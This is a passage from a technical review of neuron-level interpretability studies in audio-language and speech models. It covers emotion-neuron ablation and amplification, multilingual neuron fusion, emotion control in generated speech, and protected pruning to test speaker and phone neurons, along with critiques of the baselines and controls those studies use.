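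For each emotion, the researchers removed the top-ranked 0.5 percent of neurons (about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni) by setting their gates to zero. The test sets contained 200 or 500 new recordings per emotion. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first for the emotion whose neurons they removed (the self-effect) and then for the other emotions (the cross-effect).

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
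|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | −7.62 / −7.33 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −34.62 / −35.30 |
| Entropy | +1.04 / +0.04 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −6.49 / −1.88 |
| Mean difference | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −15.17 / −1.96 |
| Margin | −13.50 / +1.75 | −11.65 / +0.44 | −14.63 / +0.70 |
| Random neurons | +0.32 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

The largest self-effect in the table is the least informative. Removing the neurons most often active for an emotion lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on that emotion by about 35 points, but accuracy on the other emotions fell just as much. Average accuracy dropped from 53.6 percent to about 19 percent, roughly what guessing among five options would give. Researchers who reported only the self-effect and the random control would have concluded that they had found extremely important emotion neurons.

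Ablating neurons selected by the mean difference or the margin lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points for the target emotion and changed it by less than 2 points on average for the others. The margin gave a larger gap between self-effect and cross-effect in two models, while the mean difference gave a slightly larger gap in Kimi-Audio. The neurons selected by entropy were somewhat emotion-specific in Audio Flamingo 3 but not in the other two models.

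The culture study had found much the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-VL, an image model, removing the neurons most often active for a culture changed accuracy by about one point, both for that culture and for the others. Removing the neurons chosen by margin lowered accuracy by 5.52 points for the target culture and 0.64 for the others. In LLaVA-v1.6, however, choosing neurons by mean difference gave a slightly larger gap in accuracy between the target culture and the others than the margin did. Removing the neurons chosen by entropy lowered accuracy the most, by 4.43 points for the target culture and 4.44 for the others.

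### Did the models lose an ability or change their answers?

Removing the neurons that the margin selects for one emotion raises average accuracy on the other emotions, which offsets part of the loss on the target emotion. With 200 test recordings for each of five emotions, and at the average rates for Qwen2.5-Omni, removing one emotion's neurons would lose 27 correct answers for that emotion and gain 14 across the other four. Total accuracy would fall by only 1.3 points. The same calculation gives drops of 2.0 points for Kimi-Audio and 2.4 for Audio Flamingo 3.

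The simplest explanation for the gains is a shift in which answers the models tend to give, like the one Zhao, Sun and colleagues found in their study of cognitive impairment. A model that answers "anger" less often misses more angry speakers but also mislabels fewer of the others as angry. The models may also have become worse at recognizing anger, but the changes in accuracy for each emotion are not enough to tell the two effects apart.

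The way the researchers selected neurons makes this ambiguity worse. They recorded activations only for correctly identified speech, to keep the model's mistakes out of the statistics. In those recordings, the speaker's emotion always matches the model's answer, so a neuron that responds to an angry voice looks the same as one that is active whenever the model is about to answer "anger". The researchers could tell the two apart using angry recordings that the model called neutral, because only the first neuron should be active for them, but the filter removes these recordings.

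The filter also favors recordings with obvious emotions and leaves few examples of emotions that the model recognizes poorly. In IEMOCAP, the three models correctly identified only 202 to 210 of the happy recordings set aside for selection, which limited the sample to 200 recordings per emotion.

In one of two checks on emotion neurons, Lin, Yang and colleagues tested whether the neurons were tied to the emotion word itself. This was possible because their selector relies partly on written sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". They replaced "angry" with "furious" and made similar swaps for the other emotions. The new lists of neurons overlapped strongly with the old ones, and removing 1,000 to 4,000 of the new candidate neurons per emotion did nearly as much damage as removing the original ones.

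They also zeroed the neurons only at the audio positions, so that the model could process the question without interference. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition began to decline at 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618. The other tasks did not decline until 189,409, so the effect was still selective. But it took about eight times as many neurons to impair emotion recognition, which suggests that much of the original effect arose after the audio, while the model was processing the question and selecting an answer.

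### Set size, examples, layers and datasets

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman varied the share of neurons they removed from Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing even a small set mainly affected the emotion the neurons were selected for. Removing a larger set affected that emotion more but also did more damage to other emotions, so the researchers chose 0.5 percent as a compromise.

The selectors needed only a small number of correctly identified recordings per emotion to give ablation effects close to those from hundreds. The ranking therefore stabilizes quickly, but it may still be wrong. If all the angry recordings in a collection come from the same few actors, using more of those recordings will only estimate the same bias more precisely.

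To check for this, the researchers selected neurons on one dataset and removed them while testing on another. In all six combinations of source and target dataset, removing an emotion's neurons tended to hurt recognition of that emotion most. The strength of the effect varied, and neurons sometimes transferred better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably. The researchers suggest that "neutral" may be the model's answer when it detects no emotion, in which case there may be no set of neutral neurons that transfers across datasets.

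In all three models, which have 28 layers each, the selected neurons clustered in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22, with few in layers 15 to 18. This pattern may not show where the models process emotion, because the culture neurons in Qwen2.5-VL followed a similar one. They also clustered in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, and few of those chosen by mean difference were in layers 15 to 18.

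Emotion in a voice and culture in a photograph have little in common, so the pattern may come from the underlying text model or from the selectors. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL belongs to the same family. Running the selectors on shuffled emotion labels would show which layers they tend to pick when there is no real difference between the labels.

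### Amplifying the selected neurons

Amplification, the opposite of ablation, multiplies the gates of the selected neurons by $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha > 0$, instead of by zero. Ablation tests whether the model needs a set of neurons, while amplification tests whether increasing their activity pushes the model toward the emotion. A set can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if many neurons do the same job, amplifying some of them may have an effect even though the model can do without them.

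Amplifying the neurons selected by mean difference or by margin raised accuracy on the target emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points and lowered it on the other emotions by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Amplifying those selected by activation probability had almost no selective effect, and amplifying random neurons had almost no effect at all.

These gains do not mean that the models recognized emotions better. When a test has the same number of recordings for each of five emotions, a gain of 2.73 points on one emotion is nearly canceled by a loss of 0.60 points on each of the other four. For the margin, total accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points in all three models. Together with the small changes in total accuracy after ablation, this suggests that the neurons mainly influence how readily a model gives a particular answer.

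Zhao, Schuller and Sisman also tried amplifying neurons without specifying which emotion to favor. One version amplified the neurons for the emotion the model predicted on a first pass, and another amplified all emotion neurons at once. A third weighted each emotion's neurons by how active they already were. The best average gain was about one point, and Kimi-Audio usually got slightly worse. If each emotion's neurons mainly shift answers toward that emotion, amplifying them helps only when someone already knows which emotion is correct.

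Lin, Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger intervention, which shows the neurons' influence on answers especially clearly. Instead of multiplying activations, they shifted each selected neuron by the difference between its average activations for two emotions, calculated from written sentences alone. They reasoned that this keeps activations closer to values the model produces naturally. When they pushed Qwen2.5-Omni toward "happy" and played it silence, the model answered "happy" every time, compared with 20 percent of the time without the intervention and at most 45 percent with random neurons.

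Silence contains no voice, so these neurons can produce the answer without any acoustic evidence of happiness. For all five emotions, the chosen neurons also had a larger effect than five random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer, so the neurons' position in the network does not explain the result.

### Emotion neurons in twelve languages

If emotion neurons respond to emotion in general, selecting them from recordings in different languages should produce similar lists of neurons. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (August 2026), using the same three models and a fourth, MiniCPM-o 4.5. They used the margin to select neurons separately in eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu, and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing only.

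For most pairs of languages, the overlap between lists (the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one) was below 0.10. At that level, two lists of equal length share fewer than one in five of their neurons. Two random lists of this length would have an overlap of only about 0.0025, so the lists still overlapped far more than chance would predict. The full rankings were also positively correlated, and a hard cutoff at 0.5 percent can make similar rankings look more different than they are.

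More recordings in the same language did not help, as the effects leveled off at about 50 per emotion. The researchers therefore combined evidence across languages. Their fusion rule first puts the margins for each language on a common scale, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then scores each neuron by

$$S=\mu-\lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average scaled margin across languages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those margins, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement.

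Suppose one neuron scores 4 in each of two languages and another scores 7 and 1.5. The second has the higher average, 4.25, but its standard deviation is 2.75. With $\lambda=0.3$, the setting the researchers chose, the consistent neuron ranks higher, at 4 against 3.43. With $\lambda=3$, the second neuron scores −4, below a neuron that scores zero in every language. Strong penalties therefore favor neurons with consistent scores, even if those scores are low. In the experiments, the effects weakened sharply once $\lambda$ exceeded about 1, and were close to those of random neurons by about 3.

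The next table compares the fused list with the best list from any single language. Each value is the self-effect minus the cross-effect, averaged over all 12 languages, so it should be negative for ablation and positive for amplification.

| Model | Ablation, best single language | Ablation, fused | Amplification, best single language | Amplification, fused | Language-invariant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
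| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.83 | −9.92 | 3.39 | 4.45 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.66 | −17.60 | 5.44 | 6.95 | 0.52 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −7.64 | −8.03 | 5.26 | 6.14 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −6.99 | −7.07 | 3.78 | 3.47 | 0.30 |

Fusion helped a lot in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio. In the other two models, the benefit under ablation was small, and in Qwen2.5-Omni the neurons chosen from Mandarin worked slightly better than the fused set for amplification. The best single language also varied by model, and in Kimi-Audio it was Urdu, which the study classes as low-resource.

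The last column measures how much of the neurons' preference for particular emotions is the same in every language. If a neuron is active 20 points more often for anger than for other emotions in all eight languages, its whole preference is shared. If the difference is 40 points in four languages and zero in the other four, the average is still 20, but about half of the variance comes from differences between languages. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues fitted this kind of decomposition to the top 0.5 percent of neurons and found shared portions between 0.30 and 0.59.

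Those figures are hard to interpret as facts about language because each language came from a single collection of recordings, so differences in speakers, microphones and acting style count as differences between languages. Whether the recordings were acted or natural explained the similarities between collections at least as well as language relatedness did. These differences between collections probably make the shared portion look too small. Selecting neurons by their margin in the pooled data has the opposite effect, because it favors neurons with a shared preference.

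Fear and neutral speech had the highest shared portions on average, 0.50 and 0.52, but the weakest and least consistent ablation effects. Baseline accuracy helps explain this. MiniCPM-o 4.5 recognized 98.8 percent of neutral recordings and 0.8 percent of fearful ones because it answered "neutral" almost every time. Its accuracy on fear could barely fall any further, and the researchers had only 36 correct examples for selecting fear neurons, none of them in Arabic or Polish. A small ablation effect for an emotion may therefore mean only that the model was already bad at recognizing it.

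### Neurons that change how a voice sounds

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether emotion neurons do more than influence which label a model picks. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, studied models that answer with speech, asking them to repeat the words of neutral recordings in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. A separate classifier then labeled the emotion in the generated speech, so a preference for one multiple-choice option could not produce an effect.

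The researchers selected neurons using only successful attempts, in which an automatic judge detected the requested emotion and the words stayed largely the same. The margin selector again worked best overall. In Qwen2.5-Omni, doubling the gates of the selected neurons raised the share of outputs with the requested emotion by 4.27 points according to emotion2vec, a speech emotion classifier, and by 3.60 according to a second judge. Neurons for other emotions had almost no effect on average. With the entropy selector, neurons for other emotions raised the success rate more than neurons for the requested emotion did. No selector had much effect in MiniCPM-o 4.5.

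Zeroing the neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni instead made the requested emotion less common. Twenty listeners also compared original and amplified outputs in pairs. They preferred the amplified version as an expression of the requested emotion 62 percent of the time and the original 27 percent, and were undecided in the rest.

Amplification also changed what the model said. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the original text, rose from 19.0 to 29.7 percent, so listeners may have reacted partly to different words. Tripling the gates raised the gain on emotion2vec to 8.89 points, but it also raised the word error rate to 204 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors. Increasing the gates by 50 percent gained 2.00 points and kept the word error rate at 20.7 percent.

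The effect on anger remained strong for speakers whose recordings the researchers had not used to select neurons, but the effect on happiness almost disappeared for those speakers.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the useful neurons clustered in layers 11 to 15, whereas the neurons for recognizing emotion had clustered in earlier and later layers. A separate module turns the model's output into sound. Amplifying neurons selected from that module had no clear emotion-specific effect, which suggests that the language model determines the emotion before the module produces the audio.

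This study also measured how much the list of neurons depends on the filter for successful examples. When people rather than the automatic classifier judged which attempts had succeeded, the resulting lists had an average overlap of only 0.118 with the original ones, although the neurons were spread across layers in much the same way. Amplifying the neurons from the human-filtered list changed the emotion slightly less and kept more of the original words.

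Some of the difference may be noise from small samples. Emotion2vec labelled only 0.13 percent of the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts at angry speech as angry. If the filter also used emotion2vec and the success rate was similar, only one or two of the 1,200 recordings set aside for selection would have qualified, far below the limit of 50 per emotion.

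## Evidence from deleting everything else: protected pruning and speaker neurons

Protected pruning tests whether a set of neurons is sufficient for a task, whereas switching the neurons off tests whether they are necessary. Researchers keep the chosen neurons, delete most or all of the others, and measure how well the smaller model performs. If the chosen neurons are sufficient for telling speakers apart, a speech model should still identify speakers after the others are deleted.

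In their 2025 speaker study, Lin, Cheng and colleagues treat the two tests as equivalent, but a set of neurons can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 detects a deep voice, and a neuron in layer 5 depends on that signal to identify the speaker. Removing either one causes errors, but neither is enough alone. If two neurons instead do the same job, either one is enough, and removing only one causes no errors.

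*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found something close to the second case. A probe used the activations of BERT, a text model, to distinguish human writing from AI output. Copying the selected neurons' activations from one text into another flipped the probe's classification 10 to 16 times as often as copying those of random neurons. Yet replacing the activations of the same 53 to 92 neurons with their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, because thousands of other neurons available to the probe carried similar information.

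### Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights

Protected pruning needs a comparison, which is usually a model of the same size pruned by a standard rule. Both speech studies use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights:

$$s_i=\lVert k_i\rVert_1+\lVert v_i\rVert_1$$

Standard pruning deletes the neurons with the lowest scores, because small weights usually make small contributions. In the three-neuron layer from the background section, the scores are 2.5, 6 and 10, so pruning would delete neuron 1 first and keep the two gender-specific neurons.

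Like the top-1-percent rule, however, the score can change when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves its output the same. If neuron 1's key were ten times smaller and its value vector ten times larger, it would score 15.1, the highest of the three. The score also does not depend on how often a neuron is active.

The rule comes from *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which compared ways of shrinking MelHuBERT. Light pruning of individual weights or attention heads improved performance, while pruning feedforward neurons reduced it from the start. Speaker identification suffered much more than phone recognition, where removing half of the neurons raised the phone error rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The researchers concluded that feedforward layers are particularly important for identifying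 speakers, though they acknowledged that a better pruning rule might exist.

Pruning can be one-shot or iterative. One-shot pruning deletes all the unwanted neurons at once. Iterative pruning deletes a few, trains the model so that the remaining neurons can adjust, and repeats. In the speech studies, each round removes 128 neurons per layer and is followed by 25,000 training steps. Going from 3,072 neurons per layer to 512 therefore takes 20 rounds and about half a million steps.

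### Keeping only the property neurons

In their 2024 property-neuron study, Lin and colleagues used protected pruning to check the lists of neurons they had drawn up from activation counts. They kept MelHuBERT's neurons for phones, gender and pitch, deleted the other 80 percent or so, and trained what remained with the original self-supervised objective until it stopped improving. The resulting model did better at recognizing phones, identifying speakers and reconstructing pitch than a norm-pruned model of about the same size.

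They show these results only in charts, but Lin, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison for two of the tasks and published the numbers. They pruned MelHuBERT iteratively to 512 neurons per layer, 17 percent of the original number. Protecting the property neurons, rather than keeping only those with the largest weights, lowered the phone error rate from 12.28 to 10.8 percent, against 8.17 percent for the unpruned model. It raised speaker accuracy from 51.04 to 54.10 percent, against 63.96 percent unpruned. Protection recovered about a third of the loss in phone recognition and a quarter in speaker identification.

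Protecting all the lists together also makes it impossible to tell which list helped which task. For example, either the gender neurons or the phone neurons may have preserved speaker identification.

A second experiment came closer to separating them. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of MelHuBERT to recognize phones and another to identify speakers. They then alternated pruning with further fine-tuning until about 5 percent of the neurons remained, or roughly 150 per layer on average. They protected only the phone neurons in the first model and only the gender neurons in the second. Protecting these neurons improved performance in both models.

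The speaker result is stronger because the researchers found the gender neurons using audiobook recordings but tested the model on celebrity recordings, so the benefit transferred to different speakers and recording conditions. The result still does not show that the gender neurons contain speaker identity. Knowing a speaker's gender only cuts the list of candidates roughly in half, and the model had to narrow it much further. Because each round of fine-tuning used labels for the task, the surviving neurons could have learned to identify speakers during pruning even if they had contributed little before.

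### Speaker groups without speaker labels

Lin, Cheng and colleagues wanted to find neurons for speakers rather than for gender alone. They could not use individual speakers as the groups, because few neurons remain after the subtraction step when there are many groups. Suppose a neuron has a 30 percent chance of passing the activity threshold for each speaker, independently of the others. It would have a 42 percent chance of passing for exactly one of two speakers, a 12 percent chance of passing for exactly one of ten, and practically no chance of passing for exactly one of a hundred.

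The researchers therefore grouped speech into a few clusters using k-means, which also removed the need for labels. They made two kinds of cluster.

The researchers formed the sound clusters from the vectors MelHuBERT produces for each frame at layer 9. They chose this layer because its clusters correspond well to speech sounds. With three clusters, the first contained mostly vowels, the second a mixture of vowels and voiced consonants, and the third mainly voiced and unvoiced consonants.

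The voice clusters came from i-vectors, which Dehak and colleagues introduced in 2011 for speaker verification. An i-vector summarizes a whole recording by how its sounds differ from average speech. The method first models average speech as a mixture of many bell-shaped distributions of acoustic features, and joins their centres into one long vector $m$. It then describes the shifted centres $M$ for a particular recording as

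$$M=m+Tw$$

where $T$ is a matrix learned from many recordings and $w$ is the i-vector, usually a few hundred numbers. Learning $T$ requires no speaker labels. Newer speaker vectors called x-vectors perform better, but they come from a network trained with such labels.

Two i-vector clusters almost reproduced the division by gender. The first was 97.23 percent male and the second 89.82 percent female. This is consistent with the finding of Janse van Rensburg and colleagues that pitch and gender account for the largest differences between recordings in self-supervised speech models. "Speaker neurons" here are therefore neurons that distinguish two broad kinds of voice. A neuron that distinguishes one woman from another qualifies only if it also responds differently to the two clusters.

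From the clusters, the researchers built two lists for each layer. Let $S_c$ be the set of neurons active in more than 1 percent of the frames in sound cluster $c$. Let $V_{g,c}$ be the equivalent set for frames in both voice cluster $g$ and sound cluster $c$. A neuron counts for a voice cluster only if it passes in every sound cluster:

$$V_g=\bigcap_c V_{g,c}$$

The last step removes neurons that more than one cluster shares:

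$$P_{\text{sound}}=\bigcup_c S_c\setminus\bigcup_{c<j}(S_c\cap S_j),\qquad P_{\text{voice}}=\bigcup_g V_g\setminus\bigcup_{g<j}(V_g\cap V_j)$$

The cluster neurons are all the neurons on either list. The procedure is close to Lin and colleagues' procedure, but uses sound clusters instead of phones and voice clusters instead of gender. There is no list for pitch.

### What the protected models could still do

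After pruning, the researchers tested the models on four SUPERB tasks. The one-shot models kept an average of 867 neurons per layer in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0, while the iterative models kept 512 in both. The iterative models generally score lower because they are smaller, so the two schedules are not directly comparable.

| Model and neurons protected | Speaker accuracy (%) | Phone error (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) | Intent accuracy (%) |
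|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MelHuBERT, unpruned** | 63.96 | 8.17 | 57.52 | 72.24 |
| One-shot, none | 54.08 | 9.11 | 55.92 | 67.65 |
| One-shot, property neurons | 58.27 | 9.00 | 54.82 | 68.78 |
| One-shot, cluster neurons | 62.96 | 9.11 | 58.67 | 82.64 |
| Iterative, none | 51.04 | 12.28 | 54.96 | 59.32 |
| Iterative, property neurons | 54.10 | 10.8 | 57.11 | 71.13 |
| Iterative, cluster neurons | 52.66 | 12.22 | 57.52 | 68.81 |
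| **wav2vec 2.0, unpruned** | 75.18 | 5.74 | 63.43 | 92.35 |
| One-shot, none | 63.42 | 11.17 | 60.77 | 91.03 |
| One-shot, property neurons | 66.05 | 9.70 | 61.28 | 91.88 |
| One-shot, cluster neurons | 70.67 | 11.26 | 62.89 | 95.65 |
| Iterative, none | 57.41 | 14.54 | 59.34 | 89.45 |
| Iterative, property neurons | 57.35 | 14.11 | 61.39 | 91.22 |
| Iterative, cluster neurons | 58.34 | 14.34 | 59.43 | 94.06 |

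The one-shot speaker results are the best evidence in the study. Norm pruning lowered MelHuBERT's speaker accuracy by 9.88 points, and protecting the cluster neurons recovered 8.88 of them, even with 72 percent of the model's neurons removed. Protecting the property neurons recovered 4.19 points. In wav2vec 2.0, protecting the cluster neurons recovered 7.25 of the 11.76 points lost.

With iterative pruning, the benefit almost disappears. The cluster neurons recovered 1.62 of 12.92 points in MelHuBERT and 0.93 of 17.77 in wav2vec 2.0, where the property neurons recovered nothing. This may be partly because the pruned model is too small to keep every listed neuron. If the cluster lists average 867 neurons per layer, a model with only 512 per layer must drop at least 41 percent of them. The researchers do not explain how they handled this, or whether they recalculated the lists during pruning.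 The iterative experiment is therefore a poor test of whether the full list is enough.

Protecting the cluster neurons hardly changed the phone error rate under either schedule or in either model, even though one of the two lists consists of neurons specific to broad classes of sound. Protecting the property neurons did help, particularly in wav2vec 2.0, where the one-shot error rate fell from 11.17 to 9.70 percent. This may be because the property neurons include some that are specific to individual phones, and telling vowels from consonants is only a small part of recognizing phones.

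Lin, Cheng and colleagues say that speaker identification suffers most from pruning, losing as much as 23.6 percent of its original accuracy. Whether it suffers most depends on how one measures the loss, since the phone error rate in the same norm-pruned wav2vec 2.0 model more than doubled, from 5.74 to 14.54 percent.

### Scores above the unpruned model

Protecting the cluster neurons raised MelHuBERT's intent accuracy to 82.64 percent, more than ten points above the unpruned model. Accuracy also exceeded that of the unpruned model for intent in wav2vec 2.0 and for emotion in the one-shot MelHuBERT. The researchers suspect that the unpruned models overfit slightly and that pruning reduced the overfitting.

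Norm pruning to the same average size lowered MelHuBERT's intent accuracy to 67.65 percent, so a smaller network alone does not explain the improvement. The choice of neurons evidently mattered, although it is unclear why neurons selected for sounds and voices help recognize spoken commands.

These gains also make the speaker scores harder to interpret. When a pruned model outperforms the original, its vectors have changed in a way that suits the new classifier better. The same could have happened for speaker identification, where the score of 62.96 percent may reflect both a loss of the original information and an unrelated improvement.

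Such an improvement could come from extra training, since the iterative models had up to half a million additional steps. Lin, Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the one-shot models after pruning. They likely did, because removing 72 percent of a model's neurons without retraining would probably raise the phone error rate by far more than one percentage point. The result would be much stronger evidence that the remaining neurons already carried the information if the models were not retrained. If they were, giving the unpruned model the same extra training would show how much of the gain came from training alone.

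### Do the voice clusters matter?

The researchers also tested their design choices, using MelHuBERT and iterative pruning. Three experiments changed how they selected neurons for a voice cluster:

- Alternative A accepts a neuron that passes in any sound cluster, replacing the intersection with a union: $A_g=\bigcup_c V_{g,c}$.
- Alternative B ignores the sound clusters and accepts a neuron whose overall rate for the voice cluster, $B_g$, exceeds 1 percent.
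- Alternative C starts from B and also requires the neuron to pass in every sound cluster when the voices are combined: $C_g=B_g\cap\bigcap_c S_c$.

Before the final subtraction, the original rule is stricter than B, and B is stricter than A. A neuron's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in the sound clusters. If it exceeds 1 percent in every cluster, its average must do so too, and if the average exceeds 1 percent, at least one cluster must. Hence

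$$V_g\subseteq B_g\subseteq A_g$$

The other experiments increased the number of sound clusters or left one of the two lists unprotected.

| Version | Speaker accuracy (%) | Phone error (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) | Intent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51.04 | 12.28 | 54.96 | 59.32 |
| Both lists, original rule | 52.66 | 12.22 | 57.52 | 68.81 |
| Alternative A | 51.84 | 13.78 | 56.17 | 69.89 |
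| Alternative B | 51.21 | 13.48 | 56.63 | 71.55 |
| Alternative C | 50.44 | 13.79 | 55.27 | 62.53 |
| 39 sound clusters | 49.98 | 14.26 | 54.94 | 60.79 |
| 100 sound clusters | 49.19 | 14.20 | 55.36 | 60.61 |
| Voice list only | 48.84 | 14.15 | 55.29 | 64.62 |
| Sound list only | 49.86 | 13.89 | 57.23 | 69.62 |

Lin, Cheng and colleagues attribute the original rule's lead on three of the four tasks to the number of neurons each rule selects. They argue that Alternatives A and B protect too many neurons, while C finds too few in the middle layers.

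Leaving the sound neurons unprotected lowered speaker accuracy by 3.82 points, and leaving the voice neurons unprotected lowered it by 2.80. The researchers infer that the sound neurons matter more for identifying speakers, which fits earlier work where phonetic information improved speaker recognition. This is plausible because people pronounce vowels and consonants differently, but the two drops differ by only about one point, and the researchers do not report repeated runs. The two lists of neurons may also differ in length, and removing the longer one would change more of the model.

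A larger problem is that protecting either list alone gave lower speaker accuracy than norm pruning with nothing protected. If both lists contained important speaker information, protecting either one should have raised accuracy at least a little.

The versions with 39 and 100 clusters are even harder to explain. The researchers say these versions performed poorly because they found too few neurons to protect. But protecting very few neurons is almost the same as ordinary norm pruning, so these models should have scored close to 51.04 percent for speakers and 12.28 percent for phone errors. They were one to two points worse on both. Either protecting a few neurons in the wrong places hurts performance, or results vary by that much between runs. If they vary that much, the 1.62-point benefit of the full method under iterative pruning could also be noise.

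### A weak baseline

Norm pruning is a weak baseline. In *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared it with a rule that uses gradients to estimate how much removing each part would change the model's loss. They pruned attention heads and feedforward neurons in text models to 50 percent sparsity, then fine-tuned the models. The table shows average task scores.

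| Text model | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.97 | 80.72 | 81.87 |
| LLaMA-7B | 66.09 | 52.79 | 56.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.60 | 56.49 | 64.05 |

Liu and colleagues found that the rules performed similarly under light pruning but differently under heavy pruning. The speech models lost between about 70 and 95 percent of their neurons, so a weak rule could have done considerable damage. The 2022 compression study had found that gradients worked better than weight size for choosing attention heads in MelHuBERT, but it did not test gradients for feedforward neurons.

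Protecting the listed neurons could beat norm pruning simply because it keeps active neurons, so the result does not show that these neurons are special to speakers or phones. To be listed, a neuron must be among the most active in its layer more often than average for at least one group. Norm pruning has no such requirement and may keep neurons that have large weights but are rarely active. Protecting neurons that are equally active but not specific to any group would test this explanation.

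The comparison may also confound which neurons were kept with how many each layer kept. Lin, Cheng and colleagues matched the average number of neurons per layer, but let the cluster lists determine each layer's count. If norm pruning distributed its neurons differently, some of the benefit could come from giving certain layers more capacity. Their comparison with the property neurons has a related weakness. If the property lists still averaged about 600 neurons, as in the 2024 study, nearly 30 percent of the neurons in that one-shot MelHuBERT must have come from outside the lists.

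*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control. It zeroes 1,000 targeted weights in a text model and, as a control, 1,000 random weights. The random set matches the targeted set in how many weights come from each weight matrix and from each of ten size ranges within that matrix. A similar control for speech would protect random neurons that match the targeted ones in number per layer and have similar norms, then retrain the model in the same way.

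### What retraining can move

Even a large advantage over a good control would not show that the protected neurons carried the property before pruning, because retraining can change what they respond to.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured how quickly a model recovers after losing neurons. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text model, to find the names of people, places and organizations. Their neurons are coordinates of each layer's output rather than feedforward units. They ranked these neurons for place names with the PROBELESS method described earlier and removed the top-ranked half. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false detections, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

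The information had moved. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining, a layer two below it did. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most strongly to a mixture of words including "1970" and "Bronze", but after retraining it responded most strongly to words such as "Maltese" and "Palestinian". Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words already, though Lo and colleagues caution against concluding that the link is definite.

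Protected pruning may also have succeeded because the protected neurons were a better starting point for relearning speaker information, even if they did not hold enough of it to identify speakers before retraining. Retraining alone does not explain the difference between the protected and norm-pruned models, since both can benefit from it. But because of retraining, the final score cannot show where the information was beforehand.

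Lo and colleagues' study also shows why random neurons are a useful comparison. Removing the place-name neurons from DistilGPT2 lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The selected neurons were therefore less important to performance than random ones. Retraining eventually restored the original score in both cases.

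Researchers can check whether the remaining units changed roles during retraining. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) did this with a model of atoms and molecules. The importance scores of the 128 surviving channels (groups of internal features) before and after retraining had a rank correlation of 0.81, and 14 of the 16 most important channels were the same. The speech studies do not report a similar comparison. Repeating the activation counts on the retrained model would show whether the protected neurons still respond to the same sounds and voices.

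### Keeping a few neurons without retraining

A more direct test is to freeze the model, set the unwanted neurons to zero and measure its output immediately. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. One group they tested contained six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model favor words beginning with a vowel after "an".

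They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities stay the same. They compared four interventions within those six layers on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Two of the interventions spared four general-purpose neurons, which ranked among the most important for more than 20 percent of the prompts used to find the groups.

| Intervention | Effect on predictions (KL divergence) |
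|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | Median 4.99 |
| Remove six random neurons | Close to zero for most prompts |
| Remove all neurons except the four general-purpose ones | Median 3.15 |
| Keep those four and the six chosen neurons, remove the rest | Median 0.053 |

The third row shows that removing nearly everything in these layers does make a difference. If it hadn't, keeping the six neurons would have appeared to be enough whatever they did. Together, the four results let Shilov and colleagues conclude that the model needs this group and that, within these layers, the group and the four general-purpose neurons are nearly enough.

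The speech studies, by contrast, leave general-purpose neurons (those active for every group) off their lists, so one-shot pruning down to the cluster neurons deletes the general-purpose ones. If every task depends on these neurons, the model must make up for their loss during retraining, and a test without retraining could fail for that reason alone. Keeping them in both the protected and control models would avoid this problem.

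Small sufficient groups do not account for most of what Llama does. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3 percent of 10 million new prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3 percent.

### More than one set can be enough

A set that passes without retraining may not be the only one that would. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) searched for the smallest set of feedforward neurons and attention-layer channels that would let a small language model still predict the same next word or piece of a word. Keeping a median of eight of the 46,080 components at the position of the prediction was enough, while keeping eight random ones failed in all 115 cases.

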